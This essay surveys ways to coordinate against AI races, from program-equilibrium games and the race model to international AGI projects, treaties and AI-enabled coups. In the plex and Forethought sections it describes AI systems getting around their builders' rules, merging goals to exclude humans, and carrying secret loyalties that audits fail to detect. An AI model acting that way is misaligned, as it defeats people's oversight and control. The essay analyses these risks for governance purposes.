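The herders could do without a mediator if each could see how the other makes decisions. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes a kind of game, introduced by Tennenholtz, in which the players are computer programs and a third party shows each program the other's code before it acts. A herder could submit a program that limits grazing if the other program is identical and overgrazes otherwise. If both herders submit this program, each makes 10. If only one does, that program overgrazes, and the other herder makes 0 at best.

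An exact match is a fragile test, because two cooperative programs could differ by one comma. Checking what the other program would do is more useful but much harder. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate easily by sharing their code. Assadi doubts this, because a system that resembles today's neural networks may understand its own code no better than people understand their brains.

When the parties would hold back if they trusted each other, a promise of compensation may be enough to get them to do so. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* reports another result of Monderer and Tennenholtz, in which a mediator offers payments that it never has to make. Suppose two AI companies each get 10 if both pause and 0 if neither does. If only one pauses, it loses 1 and its rival gets 8. Both would rather pause together, but each is afraid of pausing alone. If an insurer promises 2 to any company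 that pauses while its rival does not, each company does better by pausing, whatever its rival does (10 against 8, and 1 against 0). Both pause, and the insurer pays nothing, but it needs enough money for both companies to believe the promise.

Deposits can also make a promise believable. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and others that countries signing an environmental treaty should hand over large sums in advance and lose the money if they break the treaty. A deposit of 2 would have the same effect on the herders as Ostrom's fine, and nobody would have to collect it afterwards. But somebody has to hold the money and decide who has cheated, and a judge who is often wrong causes the same trouble as Ostrom's inaccurate authority. The deposit must also be worth more than the gain from cheating, which is impossible if cheating might win control of the world.

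Such promises matter most when an agreement will change the balance of power. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 per cent of the land. But the land would make it stronger, and it might soon demand the rest, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would automatically enforce an agreement even if one side later changed its mind. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the design.

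The Underhanded C Contest, which asks people to write harmless-looking code that secretly misbehaves, shows how difficult that could be. According to an account that Assadi quotes, the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a disarmament scenario for the 2015 contest. In it, two countries have agreed to dismantle nuclear weapons, and a program compares measurements of each object with those of a real weapon. To protect military secrets, the program reports only "yes" or "no".

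The winning program changed how much of the data it compared, so an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have dismantled fakes, received credit for them and kept its real weapons. The code was meant to deceive expert judges who read it closely and knew that every entry contained a trick.

Assadi reports that Lennart Heim said the trick might not have worked in a language that lets a computer prove what a program does. But a proof shows only that the program meets its written specification. Two governments could still misunderstand what the specification allows, and one of them might have written it to cause that misunderstanding.

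### Tang and plex on many small AIs

Some people hope to avoid a single powerful AI by building many limited ones. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, made this case in a 2025 talk at Google DeepMind, *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*. Tang compares such AIs to kami, the spirits of Shinto tradition, because a kami that guards a river has no ambition to run the forest.

Tang does not expect AIs to stay modest by nature, so in Tang's proposal their builders would cap the resources each one can use, set a shutdown date for it, and require a new democratic decision before it can take on more work. The AIs would agree on common rules for dealing with one another. A national system would step in only when a city could not solve a problem itself.

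The evidence for this approach comes mostly from groups of people. Taiwan's government sent 200,000 text messages asking for views on fake investment advertisements, then invited 447 citizens to discuss the problem in small online groups with AI assistants. More than 85 per cent supported the resulting package, which included making platforms liable for victims' losses, and parliament passed the amendments within months. This suggests that better discussion can help people agree on a rule, although a state with courts then made the platforms obey it.

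In the comments on the talk, an AI safety writer known as plex predicted that a world of limited AIs would be unstable, for these reasons:

- Capable systems tend to turn into ones that plan far ahead to achieve goals, unless strict guarantees cover every later version.
- Systems that seek power usually end up with more of it.
- As AIs improve themselves, people become less able to steer them and easier to manipulate.
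- Several AIs could agree to merge their goals. Humans would have little to offer in the bargain, and the AIs might leave them out.
- A very capable AI finds ways around whatever rules its builders give it.

In Critch's fastest story, three automated organisations avoid a war by dividing the Earth among themselves, and the people living there have no part in the agreement.

The disagreement depends on how many unlimited AIs the limited ones catch, as a simple model with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 1 per cent of the limited AIs lose their limits each time their builders replace them with a new version, and unlimited AIs gain 10 per cent on the rest with each version. If none are caught, the unlimited AIs are in the majority after about 24 versions. If the limited AIs catch and shut down 30 per cent of them each time, the unlimited share levels off at about 4 per cent. If they catch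 less than 10 per cent, the unlimited AIs take over.

In plex's view, the numbers get worse as AI improves, because unlimited systems gain a bigger advantage and become better at hiding it. If the share of unlimited systems relative to the others doubled with each version, the others would have to catch more than half of them each time to reduce it. Even a stable share of 4 per cent would be too high if any one of these systems could cause a catastrophe.

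Tang accepted that ambitious AIs would win in a world where attack is easier than defence, and proposed making defence stronger. Another commenter questioned how quickly the drift would happen. They suggested that keeping one enormous neural network up to date might take so much energy that many specialised systems would be more efficient, and that these systems might have reasons to keep cooperating with people. Nobody has tested either view on AIs much more capable than humans. The experiments with language models in simulated fisheries and markets provide little evidence about plex's main worry, because the researchers controlled the rules and the agents could not rewrite themselves.

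### Making defence stronger

The strategy Tang was relying on comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He calls it d/acc, which Tang expands as "democratic, decentralised defence acceleration". Buterin wants to speed up the development of technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as secure software and better defences against disease.

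If defence is strong enough, a community does not need its rivals to hold back. A rival might become 99 times as rich as Bostrom's taxing power, but the taxing power could still live as it liked if attacking cost more than 99 times as much as defending. Assadi mentions North Korea, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but whose nuclear weapons and artillery give it much more influence than the size of its economy suggests.

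Tang describes ROOST, a project in which online services train their own AIs to detect images of child sexual abuse and share what they learn. Each service gets better at protecting its users without a single company setting policy for all of them.

However, defensive technology can make the country that has it more dangerous. Assadi notes that if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world. Defensive technology therefore has to spread fairly evenly, and a country that is ahead may not want to share it.

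Strong defences also don't prevent harm that crosses borders without an attack. A country can't defend itself against its neighbours' carbon dioxide, and a company can't use secure software to stop customers from preferring a faster rival. Strong defences wouldn't help people whose own ruler mistreats them, and would make it harder for outsiders to come to their aid.

### Whether smarter AI would cooperate anyway

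*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that AI won't become good at cooperating just by becoming good at everything else, so these coordination mechanisms may still be necessary. Developers train and test AI mostly on material that doesn't react, such as stored text and fixed exams. Once people start using the AI, customers, companies and other AIs change their behaviour in response to it, so it faces a different world from the one it learned about.

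The paper describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI services make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs detect the no-shows and overbook, while pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Although every system does what its designers wanted, by the end of the evening fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

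A more capable booking service would not obviously help, since it would find better ways to beat the others and they would respond. The paper concludes that developers can't produce cooperation by improving one system alone, because cooperation depends on how several parties adapt to one another. They should test AIs against opponents that learn, and design the rules for how the AIs interact.

Tewolde and colleagues' results support much of this. In games without any mechanism for cooperation, their newer models nearly always chose the selfish action, while the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most games. With a mediator, three of the newer models achieved more than 85 per cent of the possible gains. GPT-4o achieved 24 per cent, partly because it sometimes acted at random to "stay unpredictable". Greater ability seems to have helped the models use a good arrangement, but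 not to cooperate without one. However, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own score, so the experiment doesn't test how an AI with kinder instructions would behave.

### Holdouts

Voluntary methods work best when there are few parties, each can see what the others do, and all will lose something if the arrangement collapses. Companies that would all pause if each were sure the others would fit this description fairly well, as do countries that share a river or a fishing ground. These parties gain little by refusing to join, and a mediator, an insurer or a deposit can remove much of the fear of going first.

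Countries can make progress on many shared problems even if a few refuse to take part. If most countries cut their emissions, the climate benefits even though the others get a free ride. Countries that cooperate can also put pressure on those that don't, without a common ruler. For example, the countries in the agreement on CFCs restricted trade in the chemicals with those that stayed out.

Tang later offered the CFC agreement as evidence that industries can give up a profitable product. plex replied that CFCs had been fairly easy to replace, and that the world has never held back a technology nearly as valuable as AI. Tang answered that the substitutes had not been ready, and that the agreement's deadlines pushed companies to develop them. Members of an agreement have to threaten stronger penalties when staying out is more profitable, so a trade restriction that worked on refrigerant makers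 might not move a government that expected AI to make it the strongest power on Earth.

A party that prefers the race is even harder to deal with. A mediator has nothing to offer a company that expects to win and keep everything, and such a company won't hand over a deposit. Its rivals can protect themselves if defence is strong. If the company is building something that could kill people everywhere, they have to be able to stop it by cutting off its computer chips or electricity or, as a last resort, by force. A group of states could do that without creating a world government, but only if the holdout were weaker than the group.

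Gradual disempowerment might leave nobody able to apply pressure to restrain the competition. The governments and companies that would have to restrain it also gain from it each year, and the people who lose influence have less and less to bargain with. Those people might persuade their governments to agree on limits while the governments still need their work, taxes and votes.

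## Proposals for a single AI project or a treaty authority, since 2024

A company or country that expects to win the AI race has little reason to join a voluntary agreement. Since 2024, several writers have proposed dealing with such holdouts by beating them, offering them a share of the gains or forcing them to stop. Many of their arguments resemble an older mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) of what makes a race between AI developers more or less dangerous.

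### A race between AI teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of building a successful AI and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

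A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care which of them wins, and if *e* is 1, each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all *n* teams choose the same safety *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster for nothing, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal:

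*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*).

With five teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, each team chooses a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With two teams, the formula gives a safety of 1, so there is no disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 2:

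| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. Less obviously, so does teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions so that it can stay ahead.

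Extra teams occasionally make the race safer. If *µ* is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The model simplifies by assuming that all the teams dislike each other equally, choose their level of safety once, and can't inspect, sabotage or attack one another. Most importantly, it assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, so a team with no rivals would choose to do so. But if the best known precautions work only 70 per cent of the time, a lone team would still have a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A single project can therefore remove the danger of hurrying, but the danger of not knowing how to build the AI safely would remain.

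### Winning first

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should try to win the AI race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he wanted the country to build a healthy lead over China and use some of that lead for safety work once AI began improving itself rapidly. The United States would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Also in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI).

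The race model gives some support to the idea that a leader can use its lead to be safer. When every team knows everyone's capability and *e* is 1, the leader's safety equals the size of its lead. A leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.3, and one ahead by 1 chooses complete safety. But leads in the model come from luck. A real rival would try to close the gap, perhaps by stealing the leader's work, and the lead might disappear before the leader could use it for safety.

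Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose such a race, that the race might provoke a war, and that the winner might lose control of its AI. They think Aschenbrenner assumed that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. He also seemed to assume that the United States could then intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses.

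States have fought preventive wars because they feared that a rival was about to become much stronger. Hanson's 2008 warning therefore applies to any national plan to dominate through AI, since rivals may treat such a plan as a declaration of war.

A war could also start by mistake. Governments can't easily measure how much a rival's AI adds to its strength, so both sides might expect to win. If AI speeds up warfare, leaders will have less time to think in a crisis and may be tempted to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives both powers another reason to fight over it.

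China might not attack. Its leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, as many politicians do, and may be unable to destroy the American programme. The United States also has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues take these points seriously, but reply that American leaders risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take that risk if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very quickly.

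*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterring states from seeking sole control of superintelligence through the threat that rivals would sabotage their projects. This arrangement needs no central coordinator, but each side has to know roughly how advanced the other's project is and be able to stop it. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop such a project, and striking data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

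Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Someone who believed the slogan would have an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

### A project owned by governments

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, a group of governments that built a global satellite network. Intelsat's members invested money, received a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. An "Intelsat for AGI" would work like this:

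1. The United States founds it with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are essential to the supply of advanced chips.
2. Members stop anyone in their countries from training the most powerful AI models without the project's permission. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual steps of arithmetic).
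3. The project hires one or more AI companies and pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise have been.
4. Countries that stay out but respect the limit receive some of the profits, access to some of the AI, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The rest are cut out of AI-related trade.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

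This check on American power could fail because companies can buy shares but get no votes. The other founders together hold 15 per cent of the shares, and the project reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 per cent. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, just over two-thirds. The only remaining restraint would be a requirement for the other founders' consent, which the draft treaty leaves out.

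Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If technically possible, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted AI, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. These measures would make it harder for the United States to take over the project once it had succeeded, provided that American engineers couldn't disconnect the switches first.

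The United States might agree to this because it would share the cost and gain a more secure supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold equipment that chipmakers need, or to supply China instead. Forethought admits such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe superintelligence is close and that they could lose all their power.

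The proposal invites China to join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. China could buy a minority stake in a project under American control or continue on its own. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice over the original Intelsat and built a rival network, Intersputnik. If China stayed out, the project would end the race among its members but not the race with China. The project's larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner. Forethought would accept earlier AGI in return for a lead big enough to let the project pause at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months.

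### A company that anyone can buy into

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, worries that governments would take too long to set up an international project. He proposes an alternative closer to the present industry, in which one or more companies would build AGI and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country.

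The host government, probably the United States, could still ban dangerous products or halt development. But it would promise not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits. To make that promise believable, the company could put data centres in several countries and give foreign governments digital keys. The data centres would stop working unless enough of those governments regularly sent a message signed with their keys.

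Bostrom hopes that rivals who own part of the company will be less inclined to race it or sabotage it. In the race model, that would mean lower enmity, *e*. Halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60 to 20 per cent when there are five teams and none knows anyone's capability. But the effect depends on who owns the shares and who makes the decisions. A Chinese investor's profits may not reassure a general who fears American weapons. Bostrom accepts that shares alone would certainly not persuade America's rivals to give up their projects today.

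He also argues that his model is fairer than an American national project, comparing them by Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. A US national project would have a coefficient of about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake, because nearly 96 per cent of the world's people are not American.

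Control of the company could be much less equal than ownership. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, that shares might carry one, ten or a thousand votes. If the founders held 1 per cent of all shares, each with a thousand votes, and every other share had one vote, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He would prefer profits and votes to be widely spread, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

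When Bostrom published the paper online, he called the model "basically the status quo". He said he was putting it forward so that people could compare it with other options, not because he was very confident in it.

### One project or several

Bostrom does not choose between one company and many. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If the main danger is a superintelligence with the wrong aims, the leading developer needs to be able to pause and test its safeguards without being overtaken. A company with close rivals also has less influence over how people use AI, because a rival may sell the harmful products it refuses to sell. Forethought tentatively prefers a single international project, but lists abuse of power and slower innovation among the possible drawbacks.

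The race model shows why a merger might not make a race safer. Suppose three companies are competing, each knows the others' capability, *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 2. The risk of disaster is 32 per cent. If governments replace the companies with two national projects, and the rivalry becomes so bitter that *e* rises to 1, the risk rises to 42 per cent even though there are fewer teams. Combining the Western companies could therefore increase the risk if it convinced China that the West was preparing to dominate it.

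### An agreement to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants to stop everyone from building superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by members of its technical governance team, sets out a draft treaty that would halt the work until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

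They think the United States and China would have to lead. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft divides the training of AI models into three groups:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. Some models from 2025 were already over this limit.
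- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the training code uses only approved methods.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs permission.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Even if it ran perfectly, a hidden group of 16 H100s could perform only about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. It would take two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 operations but could pass the lower limit of 10^22 in about a week.

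That protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years the hidden chips could do in 27 days what had previously taken two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

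To check on research, inspectors would interview scientists, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments might be able to track that many people. But according to the draft's commentary, a few researchers working on a new method with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

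*The Tragedy of Productivity* is more pessimistic, arguing that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons because compliance is so difficult to check, new developers can enter easily, and nothing else can replace what AI offers. Entry is not yet easy for developers of the most powerful models, which need thousands of specialised chips made in a few factories. The treaty's designers are trying to use that bottleneck while it lasts.

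### The two vetoes

The treaty would have a technical agency and, above it, an Executive Council. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Other countries could join the treaty but would not have a vote on the council.

A government that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection, and the accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. In 1946 Bernard Baruch tried to remove a similar veto over punishment for atomic violations.

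The draft partly makes up for this by letting each member act on its own intelligence. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence should normally start with measures such as sanctions or visa bans. It may then sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb facilities. The other members promise not to retaliate. When the suspect is the United States or China, such action comes close to the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, with the same risk of nuclear war. Regular inspections should at least make mistaken accusations less likely.

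The vetoes could also make the treaty slow to adapt. If AI methods kept improving despite the research ban, the agency might need to lower the legal limits. Its director could do so immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days either power could reverse the change.

A country could leave the proposed treaty after giving 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making more. Even after leaving, it could face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues recognise how hard this would be to enforce, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

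Inspections also show each side how far the other has got, and in the race model that knowledge makes teams take more risks. The knowledge would do little harm while both sides had really stopped, but if the treaty collapsed, they might return to a more dangerous race than the one they had left.

### Checking what an AI is used for

The draft mainly controls the training of new AI and lets people keep using existing models. Its designers thought this was reasonable because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do much of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used it, which would be more intrusive and perhaps impossible.

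That problem may already exist. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues were describing the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering as crucial. An inspector who finds no illegal training in a data centre would now also want to know whether thousands of copies of an existing model were designing better models there.

The designs differ in who has power and in which competition they would stop:

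| Design | Who decides | Who enforces | How others check | Who can leave | Race it would end | Race it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led project | US government | United States, using its lead | Washington negotiates this after winning | Rivals never join | Among US companies, if they merge | US against China, until one wins |
| Deterrence | Each state | Rival states, by sabotage | Spying | There is nothing to leave | Open attempts to dominate, if threats work | Other AI competition |
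| Intelsat for AGI | Members, with a US majority | Members, through trade and shutdown switches | Project oversight of large training runs | The draft has no rule | Among members | Against China, if it stays out |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders and host government | Courts and host government | Company oversight and regulation | Investors can sell | Among companies, if there is only one | Between countries |
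| MIRI's agreement | United States and China | Any member, by force if necessary | Chip tracking, inspections and spying | Anyone, after giving up large AI chip clusters | Towards superintelligence | Use of existing AI and permitted smaller projects |

Only MIRI's agreement is meant to stop the race before anyone reaches superintelligence. It would also need the most cooperation from the governments that currently have the best chance of winning.

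### What the two governments are doing

In September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted the United States was ahead. His administration has said it wants global dominance in AI, and he has argued against regulation by citing the fear of falling behind. But the administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which seems inconsistent with that goal.

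Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing for superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they trace much of the talk about a race to American technology companies, which benefit from lighter regulation. Public behaviour is weak evidence of what a government might be doing in secret. But if China is not yet racing, an American attempt to win could persuade it to start.

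They recommend that both countries work together on AI safety and share what they learn. No government benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to help the other avoid it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, even though the two were enemies. Sharing safety methods would not end the race, but it could make the winner less dangerous, provided the methods didn't slow the winner down so much that it chose not to use them.

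Scher and colleagues suggest other steps governments could take before they are ready for a treaty. The United States and China could set up emergency hotlines, and countries could start tracking AI chips, test inspection methods and avoid building secret data centres. The chips would be much harder to find if governments waited until they had agreed to stop.

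## Who would control the coordinator, since 2025

Somebody would have to run a single AI project or a treaty authority. Alexander's 2014 essay contains an argument for making that person an absolute ruler. Elected officials compete for votes and donations, so they can get caught in destructive competition themselves. A monarch, Alexander wrote, is an "unincentivized incentivizer" who has already won every competition, so nothing forces him to sacrifice what he values. Alexander admitted that everyone would then depend on one man's whims, citing the Roman emperor Caligula.

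But real monarchs have not won every competition, because they have to keep their supporters. Selectorate theory starts from this need, and the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use it in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* to explain why some rulers last longer than others. The selectorate is everyone who could support a ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it that he needs. This coalition is about half the voters for a directly elected president, but it may be a few officers for a military junta.

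A ruler with a large coalition can't afford to reward each member personally, so he spends more on things that benefit everybody, such as national defence and a clean environment. A ruler with a small coalition does better to give its members money and favours. They stay loyal because a challenger who needs their help today may replace them once he is in power.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a ruler collects 1,000 units a year and has a selectorate of 1,000 people. A challenger offers to share all 1,000 units among his own coalition, but everyone expects him to choose its members at random after he wins. If a coalition needs ten people, each place is worth 100 units and a defector has a 1 in 100 chance of getting one, so defecting is worth 1 unit on average. The ruler can keep his ten backers by paying each slightly more than 1 unit, which leaves him with almost 990. If a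 coalition needs 500 people, he still has to pay each backer just over 1 unit, but he keeps only about half his income.

Even the ruler with ten backers has to satisfy those ten. If he spends their share on schools, they have a reason to support somebody else. A new ruler is the most vulnerable, because his backers don't yet know which of them he will keep. Yet Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) found in *Political Life Cycles* that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they hold power, although the size of the coalition matters more.

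The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that a dictator's allies often have power of their own and may keep it when he falls. If so, they depend on him less than the theory assumes, and Alexander's monarch is even less secure.

### A ruler who needs nobody

AI could produce the independent ruler that Alexander described. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that a dictator needs people to run the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need them if AI did this work and obeyed him. In the example above, replacing the last ten backers would save the ruler only about 10 units out of 1,000. He would gain more from the security of having nobody left who could desert him.

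A ruler who no longer depended on his generals could end a destructive competition without winning their consent, and could ignore any industry that profited from it. But the generals' ability to desert him had also limited what he could do to everyone else, so a bad ruler would be freer to do harm.

People outside the coalition can also threaten a ruler, by rebelling. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that he can respond by improving their lives or by restricting "coordination goods", such as a free press and freedom of assembly, which people need to organise a revolt. These restrictions also make the economy less productive, which reduces the income of a ruler who relies on taxes. He loses much less if his money comes from oil or foreign aid, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that rulers with such income are the best at surviving revolutionary threats. Taxes on AI companies could give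 a ruler the same advantage.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks people worry too much about whether humans will control AI and too little about who will control those humans. He argues that rich countries built their welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions. If the owners of AI no longer needed workers or soldiers, they might want to undo reforms such as public education, and would have no selfish reason to pay everyone a basic income. He presents this as unlikely but catastrophic.

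By contrast, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because AI agents may break the law or undermine the regime, and a government can't reward or punish them as it does officials. The paper also predicts that AI will leave the regime with many unemployed and angry citizens. Both problems seem most serious during the transition, while the machines are unreliable and the regime still needs people. Later, unemployed citizens would have no work to withhold, and they might face police who never changed sides.

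Another weakness is that AI depends on centralised infrastructure that is easy to attack, as *on selectorate theory and the narrowing window* notes. A ruler whose police run on a few data centres would need people to guard and repair those centres, and these people would be a new winning coalition until machines could replace them too.

Power could also become concentrated without anyone overthrowing a government. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, elections, laws and the right to strike might formally survive but stop having much effect on a small group with very powerful AI.

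### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with an AI workforce might not have to persuade any soldiers.

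The first risk is that AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an institution. A president might argue that, as commander-in-chief, he should have military AI that follows his orders. Its designers might also train it to follow the law without deciding what it should do when his orders conflict with the law. In a war or another emergency, a government might deploy such systems before anyone had settled that question.

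AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the public or the army while working for somebody else. Three researchers at Forethought think the head of a leading AI project would be best placed to arrange this, especially after replacing human researchers with AI. One generation of secretly loyal systems could then build the same loyalty into the next. In early 2025, secret loyalties would have taken a lot of human work to create and been fairly easy to find, but the researchers expected both obstacles to shrink.

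The remaining risk is that only a few people will be able to use the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons research, which may give them an advantage nobody else can match. They might also be able to hide how capable their systems are, since outsiders would have nothing comparable to test them with.

Exclusive access can begin as a sensible precaution. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking for general release. It let selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. That gave defenders a head start, but it also let one company decide who could defend themselves first. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with additional safeguards. A gap of about two months could matter much more if AI were improving itself.

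The risks reinforce one another. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional story in which the US government merges all advanced AI work into one project under a director called Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and has it make all later systems secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has the skill to notice. The army starts using the systems, and when Reeves disagrees with the president about a war, he takes over the government.

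### Safeguards and a single project

Forethought recommends setting rules for how governments and companies may use AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and spreading power and information among many people. Most of these safeguards work best when several projects have similar abilities. The table below extends Forethought's warnings about a single project to each main safeguard.

| Safeguard | With several similar projects | With one dominant project |
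|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup | A government can demand it or buy from someone else | The government has no other supplier, and whoever controls the project may be able to change the rules |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Rivals have enough skill to check one another | Outsiders are far behind, and the project's own AI auditors may share the loyalty |
| Several suppliers of military AI | No supplier controls enough force for a coup | All the suppliers depend on the same project |
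| Wide access to powerful AI | Projects compete for customers | The project has less reason to share, so the law has to require it |
| Protection against a project's own leaders | Several people must approve sensitive changes | This still works if those people don't depend on the leader |
| Divided command of military AI | No officer controls enough machines for a coup | This still works unless the machines share a hidden loyalty or weakness |

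Suppose each supplier of military AI has a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden loyalty, and a coup needs the systems of two suppliers out of three. If the suppliers are independent, the chance that at least two have the problem is about 0.7 per cent, and even then they might be loyal to different people. If all three use one project's AI to design their products, the chance could return to 5 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

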